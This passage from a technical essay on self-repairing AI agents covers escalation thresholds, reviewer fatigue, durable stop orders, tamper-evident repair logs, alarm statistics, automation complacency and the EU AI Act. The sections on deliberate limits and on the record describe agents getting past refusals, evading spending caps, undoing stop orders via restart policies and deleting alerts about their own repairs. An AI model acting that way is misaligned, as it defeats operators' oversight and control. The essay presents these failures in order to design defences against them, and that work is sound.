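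This calculation assumes that the reviewer is always right. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, allows for a reviewer who gives the correct answer with probability $q$. Shaikh's reviewer is a stronger model, but the same arithmetic works for a person. Once the agent has finished its own work, it should escalate when

$$1-p > \frac{c_r}{c_w} + (1-q)$$

If the reviewer is right 98% of the time, the threshold rises from 1.25% to 3.25%. A payment with a 3% chance of error no longer justifies a review, because the review would cost $5 plus an average of $8 for the reviewer's mistakes, compared with $12 for letting the agent pay. The formula treats the reviewer as equally accurate on every case, but people may well do worse on the difficult cases that agents send them, which would raise the threshold further.

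### Agents are poor judges of their own error rate

Both formulas depend on the chance of error, and a model's own estimate of that chance is not very reliable. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models predict outcomes such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. They told each model how accurate a simple rule was for cases of that kind, then let the model act on its prediction or escalate.

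The prediction accuracy at which a model escalated half the time was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family. For two other models the estimate was above 100%, meaning that they tended to escalate however accurate the prediction was. A team that replaces one model with another could therefore double its review queue or nearly empty it without changing any rule.

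When the models had no accuracy figure, their behaviour implied overconfidence in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. Averages can hide errors in a model's confidence. GPT-5-mini's behaviour implied an accuracy of 80% overall, close to its actual 78%, but the implied figure was 38 percentage points too low in one condition and 27 too high in another.

Telling the models about the costs helped if they also reasoned before deciding. When a wrong answer cost four times as much as a review, GPT-5-mini's share of correct decisions rose from 65% to 87%. Extra training brought a small Qwen model close to 100%, but only when the prompt contained an accuracy figure. Without one, the model made one up and scored about 84%. The study covers only yes-or-no decisions with fixed costs, and most of its models were small, so leading models may do better.

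With a threshold as low as 1.25%, even slight overconfidence matters. An agent that is right 97% of the time but estimates its accuracy at 99% will pay without requesting a review, losing $12 on average when a review would have cost $5.

It is better to estimate the error rate from checked results. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, trains a separate model to predict when the main model is wrong, and sets the threshold using cases held back from training. For payments, the operator could audit a sample of each type of invoice. The samples need to be large. If an audit of 400 payments finds five errors, the measured rate is 1.25%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.9%.

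### When reviewers cannot keep up

Suppose the agents complete 10,000 runs a day and escalate 2% of them. At six minutes each, the 200 reviews take 20 hours, which is full-time work for three or four people. At $50 an hour, each review costs the $5 in the example. The earlier detector with a 5% false alarm rate raised 585 alarms on the same number of runs, which would take 58 hours to review.

If the company has only 10 hours of reviewing time a day, 100 cases a day go unreviewed. After ten working days, 1,000 cases are waiting, and a new case will wait another ten days for review. Delaying a payment that long may do as much harm as paying the wrong amount.

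When reviewers work faster to keep up, review can become a formality. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes several ways this happens: reviewers come to trust the automated output too much, repeated requests tire them until they approve by reflex, and over time they may lose the skills they need to spot a mistake. This can go on for a long time before a serious error gets through.

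*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who tires while judging 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%.

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the agent escalates everything |
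|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, escalating everything is less safe than escalating a carefully chosen subset. Turan says this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has yet fitted to data from real reviewers. The percentages mean little outside this difficult test set, but the direction of the effect is plausible.

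Operators can measure whether it is happening to them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise when the cases get more complicated. Reid and colleagues recommend a more direct test, which is to slip known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 18 of 20 fake invoices on a quiet day and 11 of 20 on a busy one, the operator has found the limit. (The fakes need a block further down the line, so that a mistaken approval doesn't pay anyone.)

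When the queue exceeds that limit, Reid and colleagues would slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that when there are too many escalations, the system should automatically restrict what the agent may do or require a second approver. It also proposes recording who gave each approval, so that approvals given without thought can be traced to a person. Recording names seems less useful if the problem is that one person has 20 hours of work to do in a day.

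Operators can also reduce the load without more staff by reviewing cases in order of expected loss and by grouping cases with the same cause. If there is time to review only 100 cases and the hundredth has an expected loss of $9, the practical threshold for reviewing a possible $400 error has risen from a 1.25% chance of error to 2.25%, and the operator should record that as a decision. Grouping helps when, for example, the rate provider goes down. All 200 foreign invoices might escalate separately and take 20 hours to review, whereas deciding once whether to use the second provider tonight takes six minutes.

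### Limits that are not faults

A repair loop compares a system's actual state with its intended state and tries to remove any difference. If an agent can't open a file because it lacks permission, the loop can easily treat this as a fault, even though somebody set the restriction on purpose and the system is already in the state its operators want. The same is true when an agent reaches a spending cap or receives a stop order. These deliberate limits must never enter the repair loop.

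If they do, the loop will try its usual repairs (another tool, another account, another plan) until one of them gets past the limit. A more capable loop is more likely to get past it because it is better at finding alternatives. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, an agent got past refusals once it could change file permissions. In 2026, AI developers reported that some of their agents had acted outside their authorised scope.

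AWS's *AGENTREL07-BP02 Enable automatic recovery from agent execution failures* groups permission denials with invalid inputs as errors that an agent shouldn't retry. But it also recommends fallbacks for persistent failures and substitute tools for failed tool calls, and it doesn't exempt permission denials from either. A system built from this page alone might respond to a denial by looking for a tool with broader access. Permission denials need a separate category, in which the agent may only stop that part of the work and report the denial.

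Some deliberate limits look like faults. When an agent sends too many requests, the provider may reply that it has exceeded its quota, and the agent can reasonably wait or switch to another provider. A company's own spending cap may produce almost the same message, but switching providers would then evade the cap, and the company would find out from the second provider's bill. The cap should therefore apply to the agent's total spending across providers, and its error should have a distinct code that the orchestrator checks before it looks for a repair.

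When an agent is refused access, it should ask the person who manages the permission, even though many refusals are mistakes, such as an expired password or a new folder that someone forgot to grant access to. The agent usually can't tell from the message whether a refusal is a mistake, but that person can check quickly. Stopping each time can waste a lot of time, but the agent can carry on with any work that doesn't need the blocked access while it waits.

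A limit on one agent must also cover work it delegates to other agents. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority at every sensitive step instead of accepting a request just because another agent sent it. They add that if a permission is withdrawn during a task, the agents already working on it must be interrupted.

### Making a stop order last

A repair loop can undo a stop order even when no language model is involved. If a person stops an agent but ordinary supervising software still lists it as "should be running", the software will restart it.

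Docker's *Start containers automatically* and *systemd.service(5)*, the manual page for the program that manages services on many Linux computers, give the exact behaviour:

| How a person stops the agent | Supervisor's setting | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Docker's stop command | "always" | It stays off until Docker itself restarts, then runs again |
| Docker's stop command | "unless-stopped" | It stays off, even after Docker restarts |
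| systemd's stop command | "always" | systemd doesn't restart it |
| Ending the process directly | "always" | systemd restarts it |

The first row carries the greatest hidden risk. Someone stops a misbehaving agent on Friday and confirms that it is off. On Sunday the server installs an update and reboots, and Docker starts again and restarts the agent. Even systemd's "on-failure" setting, which the manual recommends for long-running services, restarts a process that someone has force-killed, because systemd counts a forced kill as a failure.

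A reliable stop order therefore has to change the recorded desired state. In Kubernetes, for example, an engineer can set the desired number of copies to zero. The control loop then enforces the stop order by shutting down any copy that appears.

An agent may have several such records. A schedule might start it every night, a queue might start it for each new invoice, and a second supervisor might operate independently of the first. Docker warns against combining its restart policies with another process manager. A checkpoint from before the stop order doesn't contain the order, so an agent that resumes from one must check for it outside its own memory. If the agent has started sub-agents, the order must reach them too. Reid and colleagues recommend passing shutdowns down the chain and giving each sub-agent a time limit, in case the order doesn't arrive.

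### What to hand over

A person who gets a call at three in the morning needs to understand the problem quickly. A good handover covers what failed, what the agent tried, what has already changed, what is uncertain and what state the system is holding while it waits. For the payment agent, it might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| What failed | The main rate provider has not answered since 02:00 |
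| What the agent tried | Two retries, then the second provider, which gave 1.07. Yesterday's rate was 1.098 |
| What has already changed | The agent has paid 140 of 200 invoices, all at a rate of 1.10 |
| What is uncertain | Whether 1.07 is correct, and whether payment 141 reached the bank |
| Safe state | The agent is sending no payments. Invoice 141 and the 59 after it are on hold |
| Decision needed | Which rate to use for the last 59 invoices, by noon. Without an answer they stay unpaid |

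The row showing what has already changed is probably the most important part of the handoff, because a person who doesn't know that payment 141 was sent may send it again. Ordinary code should compile that row and the list of attempts from the trace, because the agent's own account may contain the error that caused the problem. The agent's reasoning is still useful to a reviewer, but it should appear under a separate heading as an opinion.

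AWS suggests that an escalation include the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and the run's history, with the key points first and the full record in storage. A reviewer who sees only the proposed action would mostly be guessing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that each escalation should be linked to the state it paused. The link matters when a reply takes hours, because by then the main provider may be working again or a colleague may have paid invoice 141 by hand. The agent should check for such changes before it resumes.

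The approval should also be specific. Under the scheme in *Law at the Speed of AI*, the system carries out exactly the action the person approved. Approving "Pay these 59 invoices at 1.098" instead of saying "go ahead" leaves the agent no room for interpretation.

If nobody answers in time, AWS would ask a second reviewer and then fall back to a safe default, typically blocking the action. Blocking suits a payment, where a delay usually means a late fee, but works much less well for a failed booking site, which stays down during the wait. Operators have to choose the safe default for each task in advance, and in some cases it will be a rollback to the last working version.

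### Agents that escalate to one another

An escalation can also go to another agent and never reach a person. Suppose the payment agent can't get a rate and asks the treasury agent. The treasury agent needs to know how urgent the payment is and asks the scheduling agent, which asks the payment agent. All three are now waiting, but each still responds to health probes, so no alarm goes off.

AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP02 Design multi-agent handoff procedures with human-in-the-loop escalation* recommends treating any wait beyond a time limit as a possible deadlock, then automatically reassigning the task, notifying a person, or both. But if the limit is ten minutes and each agent hands the case over after nine, the case can circulate all night. Each case should therefore have an overall deadline and a handover count that don't reset when it changes hands. After, say, three handovers or 30 minutes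 in total, the case should go to a person, whatever the agents propose.

AWS also recommends that an agent pass a task to another agent when it can't do the task itself, and to a person when confidence is low, the stakes are high or the retry budget has run out. Asking a second agent with the same doubts and evidence doesn't settle who has the authority to decide.

The call should go to one named owner, because everyone who reads a shared inbox can assume that someone else is dealing with it. Reid and colleagues want every agent's identity linked to a named person accountable for its configuration and behaviour, and want reviewers to have the power to stop the agent, withdraw its tools or reverse its actions. The owner also needs a deputy, and the contact details have to be current. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* recommends rehearsing how staff would do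 the agent's work by hand. The owner may have to arrange that manual work if the agent stays off for a day.

### AWS's rule about unrecoverable failures

AWS's *Agent monitoring, management and recovery* sets a much narrower condition for calling a person. It recommends first classifying failures, then retrying the transient ones and using fallbacks for the persistent ones, so that "only genuinely unrecoverable failures reach human attention".

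There is a good case for repairing most failures without calling a person, since most are harmless and operators learn to ignore constant alerts. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* argues that relying on manual recovery scales poorly and can turn routine problems into incidents. Classifying a failure before trying to repair it can also bring people in sooner, because the system skips retries that can't succeed.

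The rule's weakness is the word "unrecoverable", because almost any failure is recoverable if the system accepts a poor enough substitute. In the original payment example, five of the six options finished the task, including inventing an exchange rate, so under this rule none of those five would have reached the finance desk. AWS lists cached answers alongside human review queues as fallbacks in a mature system. A cached answer is fine for a shop's opening hours but could be costly for an exchange rate. The rule also doesn't protect against silent failures, because it covers only those the system has detected.

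It would also leave reviewers with only the failures that automatic repair could not fix, so they would get the hardest cases and no practice on easier ones. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving a share of ordinary decisions for people, partly to keep up their skills.

AWS's pages as a whole are more cautious than this one sentence. They call for approval before high-risk or irreversible actions, notice of medium-risk ones, escalation when confidence is low, and a message to users whenever a fallback reduces quality. But a repair can be both a successful recovery and a high-risk action, and the sentence about unrecoverable failures doesn't settle which rule comes first. The approval rule should take priority. Before a repair starts, the orchestrator should look up the repair's authority level, and a repair that needs approval should wait for it even if the agent could finish the task without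 help.

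## What operators should be told about successful repairs

Most successful repairs don't need anyone's approval, so the agent doesn't hand over to an operator. If the payment agent switches to its backup rate provider at two in the morning and pays every supplier correctly, the operator doesn't need to be woken, but does need to learn within a day or so that the agent has no backup left.

### What each repair should leave behind

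Ordinary code can write a record while the repair is happening. For the switch of provider, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 7 October 2026, 02:14:05 to 02:16:40 |
| Trigger | Three calls to the main provider, each with no reply in 30 seconds |
| Inferred cause | Outage at the provider |
| Action | Switched to the second provider |
| Versions | Configuration 41 before, 42 after. Same model and instructions |
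| Verification | 1.101 is within 1% of yesterday's 1.098. No third source checked |
| Side effects | One payment of €99,909 sent at the substitute rate |
| Expiry | Returns to the main provider at 18:00 unless someone renews the switch |

The trigger and the inferred cause need separate fields because the trigger is observed, while the inferred cause may be wrong, as it was in about 30% of STRATUS's successful repairs in SREGym. Operators should be able to see "unknown" as the cause, since forced guesses would distort later counts of repairs by cause.

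The verification field should name the check and what it didn't cover, and the check should be made against the outside world instead of the agent's account of it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people supervise Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. One participant had the agent order a pizza with two side dishes. The agent logged that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant read this and believed it, but the cart held only two.

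The record of a repair's side effects should include any assumptions the agent made, such as that the second provider's rate contained no fee. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that a list of an agent's actions leaves out information the agent looked for and didn't find, sources it never consulted, and decisions that mattered but didn't seem important enough to interrupt anyone. A repair is often a decision of this last kind. Recording such decisions when the agent makes them is easier than finding them later. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark for monitoring programs that try to find these decisions and the evidence for them after the fact.

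Failed repairs need records as well. Without the two failed retries, the switch of provider would look like a response to a single timeout.

### Why the agent should not be able to edit the record

A fault that requires repair may also damage the agent's memory of what happened. In Khan's tests, only a separate ledger showed that CrewAI had run a step twice. An agent that can edit its own harness might also treat a growing list of repairs, or the alert it triggers, as another fault to fix, and it could stop the alert by deleting the list.

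The orchestrator should write the record of each repair, using credentials that the agent doesn't have. A gateway that handles every tool call would also work well, because the agent couldn't leave a call out. The agent can add its own explanation in a separate field. Corrections should be added as new entries, with the original left in place.

A hash chain makes later changes detectable. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text, and that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. Each entry's hash covers the entry and the previous hash:

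$$h_i = H(r_i,\; h_{i-1})$$

Here $r_i$ is the text of record $i$ and $H$ is the hash function. If someone edits record 50, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. Someone who can rewrite the whole chain can also recalculate the hashes, so the system has to copy the latest hash somewhere else every hour or so, such as to a server run by another team. The chain protects only the records that went into it, and it can't detect a diagnosis that was wrong when it was recorded.

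### Figures that show masked faults

Nobody will read 200 records a day, but a few figures can summarise them:

- First-attempt success is the share of calls that succeed at the first try with the approved first choice of tool or model.
- Attempts per completed task counts every try, including those with substitutes.
- The fallback share is the proportion of completed work in which a substitute supplied any part.
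- Time spent degraded is the share of operating hours during which a workaround was in force or a spare was missing.
- Repeat repairs are the number of repairs with the same inferred cause in a set period.

Suppose the payment agent looks up 1,000 exchange rates over five nights. It tries the main provider up to three times before trying the second. The table compares a healthy main provider, which fails on 2% of calls, with one that fails on 20%. In the last column, the orchestrator has permanently made the second provider its first choice, and that provider also fails on 2% of calls.

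| Figure | Healthy | Failing | Permanent switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups completed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| First-attempt success with the main provider | 98% | 80% | 0% |
| Attempts per lookup | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.02 |
| Fallback share | 0% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Time spent degraded | 0% | Almost 0% | 100% |
| Lookups with a timeout | 20 | 200 | 20 |

Dashboards usually show completion, which is the same in all three columns. First-attempt success has to mean success with the approved provider. If it included success with whichever provider the agent tried first, the figure would return to 98% as soon as the orchestrator switched permanently, and the loss of the spare would look like a recovery.

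Operators also need separate figures for each tool. If ten tools get equal use and each fails 2% of the time, an increase to 20% in one of them raises the overall rate only to 3.8%.

All these figures depend on something detecting the fault. If the agent starts inventing a rate after the first timeout and the orchestrator accepts it, attempts per lookup fall and the fallback share stays at zero. An unexplained improvement is therefore also worth investigating.

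### A rule for raising an alarm

Suppose a system makes 1,000 tool calls a day and normally 2% of them need a recovery, or 20 a day. The number varies by chance, and an alarm should go off only when it rises further than chance would readily explain. A common method from factory quality control sets the limit three standard deviations above the normal rate. If recoveries are independent of one another, the standard deviation of the daily rate is

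$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{1000}} \approx 0.44\%$$

so the limit is 2% + 3 × 0.44%, or about 3.3%. The alarm goes off at 34 recoveries in a day.

| True recovery rate | Chance of an alarm on a given day | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (normal) | 0.25% | About 400 days |
| 2.5% | 5% | 3 weeks |
| 3% | 25% | 4 days |
| 4% | 85% | 1 day |
| 5% | 99% | 1 day |

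The rule produces about one false alarm a year and will almost certainly catch a rise to 5% on the first day. The earlier alarm on visible failures would not have gone off until 38% of calls were failing.

The alarm works less well for a smaller system. With 200 lookups a night, the limit is 5%, and a rise to 5% sets off the alarm only about half the time. Combining five nights gives 1,000 lookups and restores the original limit, but it slows the response.

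Real recoveries also cluster, because one congested half hour can produce a dozen, so the limit should be based on the variation in past daily totals instead of the formula. If the standard deviation of those totals is 9 recoveries instead of 4.4, the limit rises from 33 to 47 a day, and a rise to 5% will set off the alarm on only a little over half of days.

The software should compare the current rate with the rate in a fixed period that a person has approved as normal. Suppose it instead updated the normal rate from the last 30 days, and the true rate climbed by one percentage point a month. The 30-day average would climb too, about half a point behind, and the limit would climb with it. After four months, the rate would have gone from 2% to 6% with roughly one alarm a month, each of which could pass for a false one.

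A lower limit is useful too. Three standard deviations below 2% is about 0.7%, so fewer than seven recoveries in a day would be suspicious. The tools may have improved, or the detector may have stopped working, like the 67 empty checks in Wu's system.

### Telling people without flooding them

Operators should see routine repairs as daily totals. The message might have one line per cause, with today's count, the normal count and the number of workarounds in place. A single repair should interrupt someone during working hours only if it changes the risk, for example by using up the last spare.

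Causes that come up less often than timeouts need a different rule, because a daily rate is too noisy for them. The system could open a ticket for a named owner after the third repair with the same cause in seven days, and add later repeats to that ticket. If a harmless cause occurs at random once a week on average, about 8% of weeks will contain three or more repairs, which means about four tickets a year. A memory leak that crashes the agent every night produces a ticket on the third night. The threshold is a matter of judgement, but choosing one is better than letting the agent restart 300 times a year without a ticket.

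Sampled audits cover the repairs that look successful but aren't. Someone takes a random sample of tasks marked "recovered" and checks the results against a source that the agent didn't use, such as the rate the bank applied. With an audit of 60 tasks, the chance of finding at least one wrong result is as follows:

| Recovered tasks that are really wrong | Chance of finding at least one in 60 |
|---|---|
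| 10% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 95% |
| 1% | 45% |

If a system makes 20 recoveries a day, auditing three of them daily will cover 60 in 20 days. Even if all 60 are right, the true error rate could still be close to 5%. Each type of repair should have its own sample, because a mixed sample would contain mostly retries, and successful retries have little in common with rates the model supplied from memory. Comparing the repaired tasks with a matching sample of tasks that needed no repair shows whether the repairs are causing the errors.

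### What long experience of automation suggests

This assumes that people who receive good information will use it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gives reasons to doubt that. She wrote about chemical plants, power stations and cockpits, where operators watched a process that mostly ran itself.

Bainbridge's central argument is that operators lose their skills without practice. An experienced operator changes a plant's output smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects. Someone who has spent years watching may have become inexperienced again. Yet operators take over from the automation only when something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge also mentions a worry that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once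 run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

An operator who takes over also doesn't understand the system's current state. Operators who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act within a minute can't do that. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

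Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" cites Mackworth's vigilance experiments as evidence that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm could do the watching, but Bainbridge asks who will notice when the alarm isn't working. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A daily repair summary with a box to tick would probably fail for the same reason.

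Bainbridge, like Norman after her, saw that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for its effects until it is beyond control. She wanted the automation to monitor for unusual corrections, and wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously". A self-healing system needs to make failures obvious to operators, but not necessarily to users.

Her paper is a short argument that draws on other people's studies, and the operators it describes worked valves and control columns by hand. Her point about practice applies to agents only if staff used to do the agent's work. Where they did, her remedy is easy to copy. She suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or using a simulator if that seems laughable. A finance team could prepare one night's payments by hand each month.

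Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on how people monitor reliable machines. They found that people don't check automation closely enough when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention. This complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people use a flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with engine malfunctions, sometimes missing one. When the system's reliability stayed constant, they caught about a third of the malfunctions it missed. When its reliability alternated between high and low every ten minutes, they caught about four in five. People whose only task was to watch the engines did very well in both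 cases. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), people without an automatic aid responded to 97% of the events that mattered, while people whose aid failed to flag those events responded to 59%.

Operators of AI agents usually have other work, and the agents' repairs usually succeed, so the operators' situation resembles the worse condition in the first experiment. The percentages may not carry over, because the participants in these studies spent hours with an unfamiliar simulator, not years with a system they were responsible for.

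### People who supervise AI agents

Recent experiments with AI agents give similar results. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a visible defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in the other two it had a silent defect and passed the checks. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions.

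Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases in which they did not, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had not simply accepted the code, because in 65 of the 71 cases they made at least one check of their own. The trouble lay in the choice of check:

| Stage reached | Silent-defect tasks |
|---|---|
| Made a check beyond the required one | 65 |
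| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could show the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Resolved it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not.

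An operator who sees a repaired task marked "completed" is in much the same position as someone looking at code that has passed its checks. A general warning that the checks were limited did not prevent most of the participants' misses. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that systems show what a passed check establishes and which requirements remain untested, though they have not tried this. In the repair record, "No third source checked" shows the operator what was not tested.

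Beginner programmers resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. This supports Bainbridge's point that supervisors need to be able to do the work themselves. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they caught and 5.8 on those they missed, although finding a defect also gives them more to do.

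A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second result comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. Overall, people did no better after a visible failure than before one. The tasks were also short and low-stakes, and their difficulty varied widely, with success rates from 8% to 75%.

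More detail about an agent's steps doesn't necessarily help. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with 12 participants each. In the first, people used Magentic-UI's standard display, a long list of actions with summaries. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The second study compared three summaries, and a list of the task's requirements worked best. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, and many who accepted a wrong answer said the process had looked reasonable.

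The third study tested a new display built around the requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right (0.85). A well-designed repair report could have the same effect, so designers should measure whether readers find planted errors as well as asking whether they like the report.

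*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that reviewing outputs alone can't reliably catch agents' errors, and these two studies are consistent with this. But both studies used artificial tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most research on the subject either uses such tasks or makes conceptual arguments, so there is little evidence about operators who supervise a live system for months.

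### Drills that test the notice as well as the repair

Engineers often inject faults to test whether a system recovers. These drills should also test whether the operator learns of the fault, and a system should have to pass both tests.

| Injected fault | The repair works if | The notice works if |
|---|---|---|
| The main rate provider goes down for an hour | The second provider supplies every rate | The owner learns the same day that no spare was left |
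| 5% of calls time out | Retries succeed | The alarm goes off on the first day |
| The main provider returns 1.07 | The verifier rejects it and the agent holds the payment | The owner receives both rates and the amount at stake |
| The verifier approves everything | A later check stops a planted bad invoice | The owner learns that the verifier has failed |
| The alert channel goes dead | Payments continue | Someone asks why the daily summary didn't arrive |

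The last row addresses Bainbridge's question about who monitors the alarm system. This check works only if the summary arrives every day, even when there is nothing to report, because otherwise operators could take a missing summary as a sign that all is well.

Owners can receive a message without understanding it, so after each drill someone should ask the owner which component failed, what the system used in its place and when the workaround ends. The share of owners who can answer within, say, five minutes is a better measure than the share of messages delivered. Ten passes in a row are weak evidence, since a system that informs its owner only 74% of the time would pass ten in a row about once in 20 tries. To have the same chance of passing 30 in a row, a system would have to inform its owner 90% of the time.

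Bainbridge warned against a proposal to raise the failure rate artificially to keep operators alert, because she thought they would then stop trusting the system. But the experiment with alternating reliability suggests that some unpredictability helps. A sensible compromise is to run most drills on a copy of the system with test invoices and tell people afterwards which faults were drills. Records of drills also need a label so that the drills don't count towards the normal recovery rate.

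Operators should also see which drills they missed. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. They chose better checks and understood the results of those checks better, though they didn't check more often. Their confidence in wrong answers hardly fell. Every participant received this feedback, so ordinary practice may explain part of the improvement.

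### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of this for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III covers uses such as credit scoring and screening job applicants, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices and machinery. An agent that only pays suppliers probably falls under neither annex, but one that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk. Both may use the same repairs, such as switching to a smaller model when the usual one is overloaded.

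The Act separates providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, from deployers, who use it. Four provisions matter most for self-repair:

| Provision | Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime | Provider |
| Article 14 | People must be able to oversee the system, detect anomalies, override its output and stop it | Provider, through design and instructions |
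| Article 26 | Competent people must oversee the system, and the deployer must monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months | Deployer |
| Article 43(4) | A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure that shows the system meets the Act | Provider |

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the requirement that logs help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, and that they support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* turns this into engineering measures, such as logging every model call and checking for gradual drift. Article 14 also expects providers to help overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest that awareness may not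 achieve much.

Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. The deployer must also report serious incidents. It can't meet these duties if automatic repairs have hidden the fault.

Article 43(4) has an exception relevant to lasting repairs. If a system continues to learn after it goes on the market, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications. For instance, a provider could document that the agent may lengthen its retry wait to at most five seconds.

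None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports, and postponed them. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, lists automatic logging, human oversight and conformity assessments among the obligations affected:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
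|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

### What the Act leaves open

Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention repairs, so it isn't clear which ones a system must log. Switching to a weaker model while ranking job applicants could well create a risk. A single retry almost never does, but a rise from 20 retries a day to 200 might be the first sign of one. Logging every repair is the safe course. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for a fault that grows slowly, because the operator may no longer have records from when the system was working properly.

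It is also uncertain whether an agent that rewrites its instructions "continues to learn" in the sense of Article 43(4), since its model stays the same. If it does, it is unclear how precisely a provider must describe a change in advance. A range for a retry wait is precise, but "The agent may revise its instructions to recover from errors" could cover almost any change, and accepting it would leave the rule with almost no effect. Small edits are also hard to classify, because 50 of them together may alter a system substantially even if no single one does.

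It is also unclear who is responsible for a self-repair. Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the duties of a provider. If the agent modifies itself on the deployer's computers, using repair software that the provider built, each company could argue that the other made the modification.

Logging a repair is also different from telling someone about it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many failures come from unclear roles and from oversight that nobody carried out. For repairs, that would mean recording who received the notice and how they responded. The Act sets no threshold for reporting a repair to a person. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions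 for use, so if those instructions mention only completed tasks, a deployer could follow them and never look at the recovery rate.
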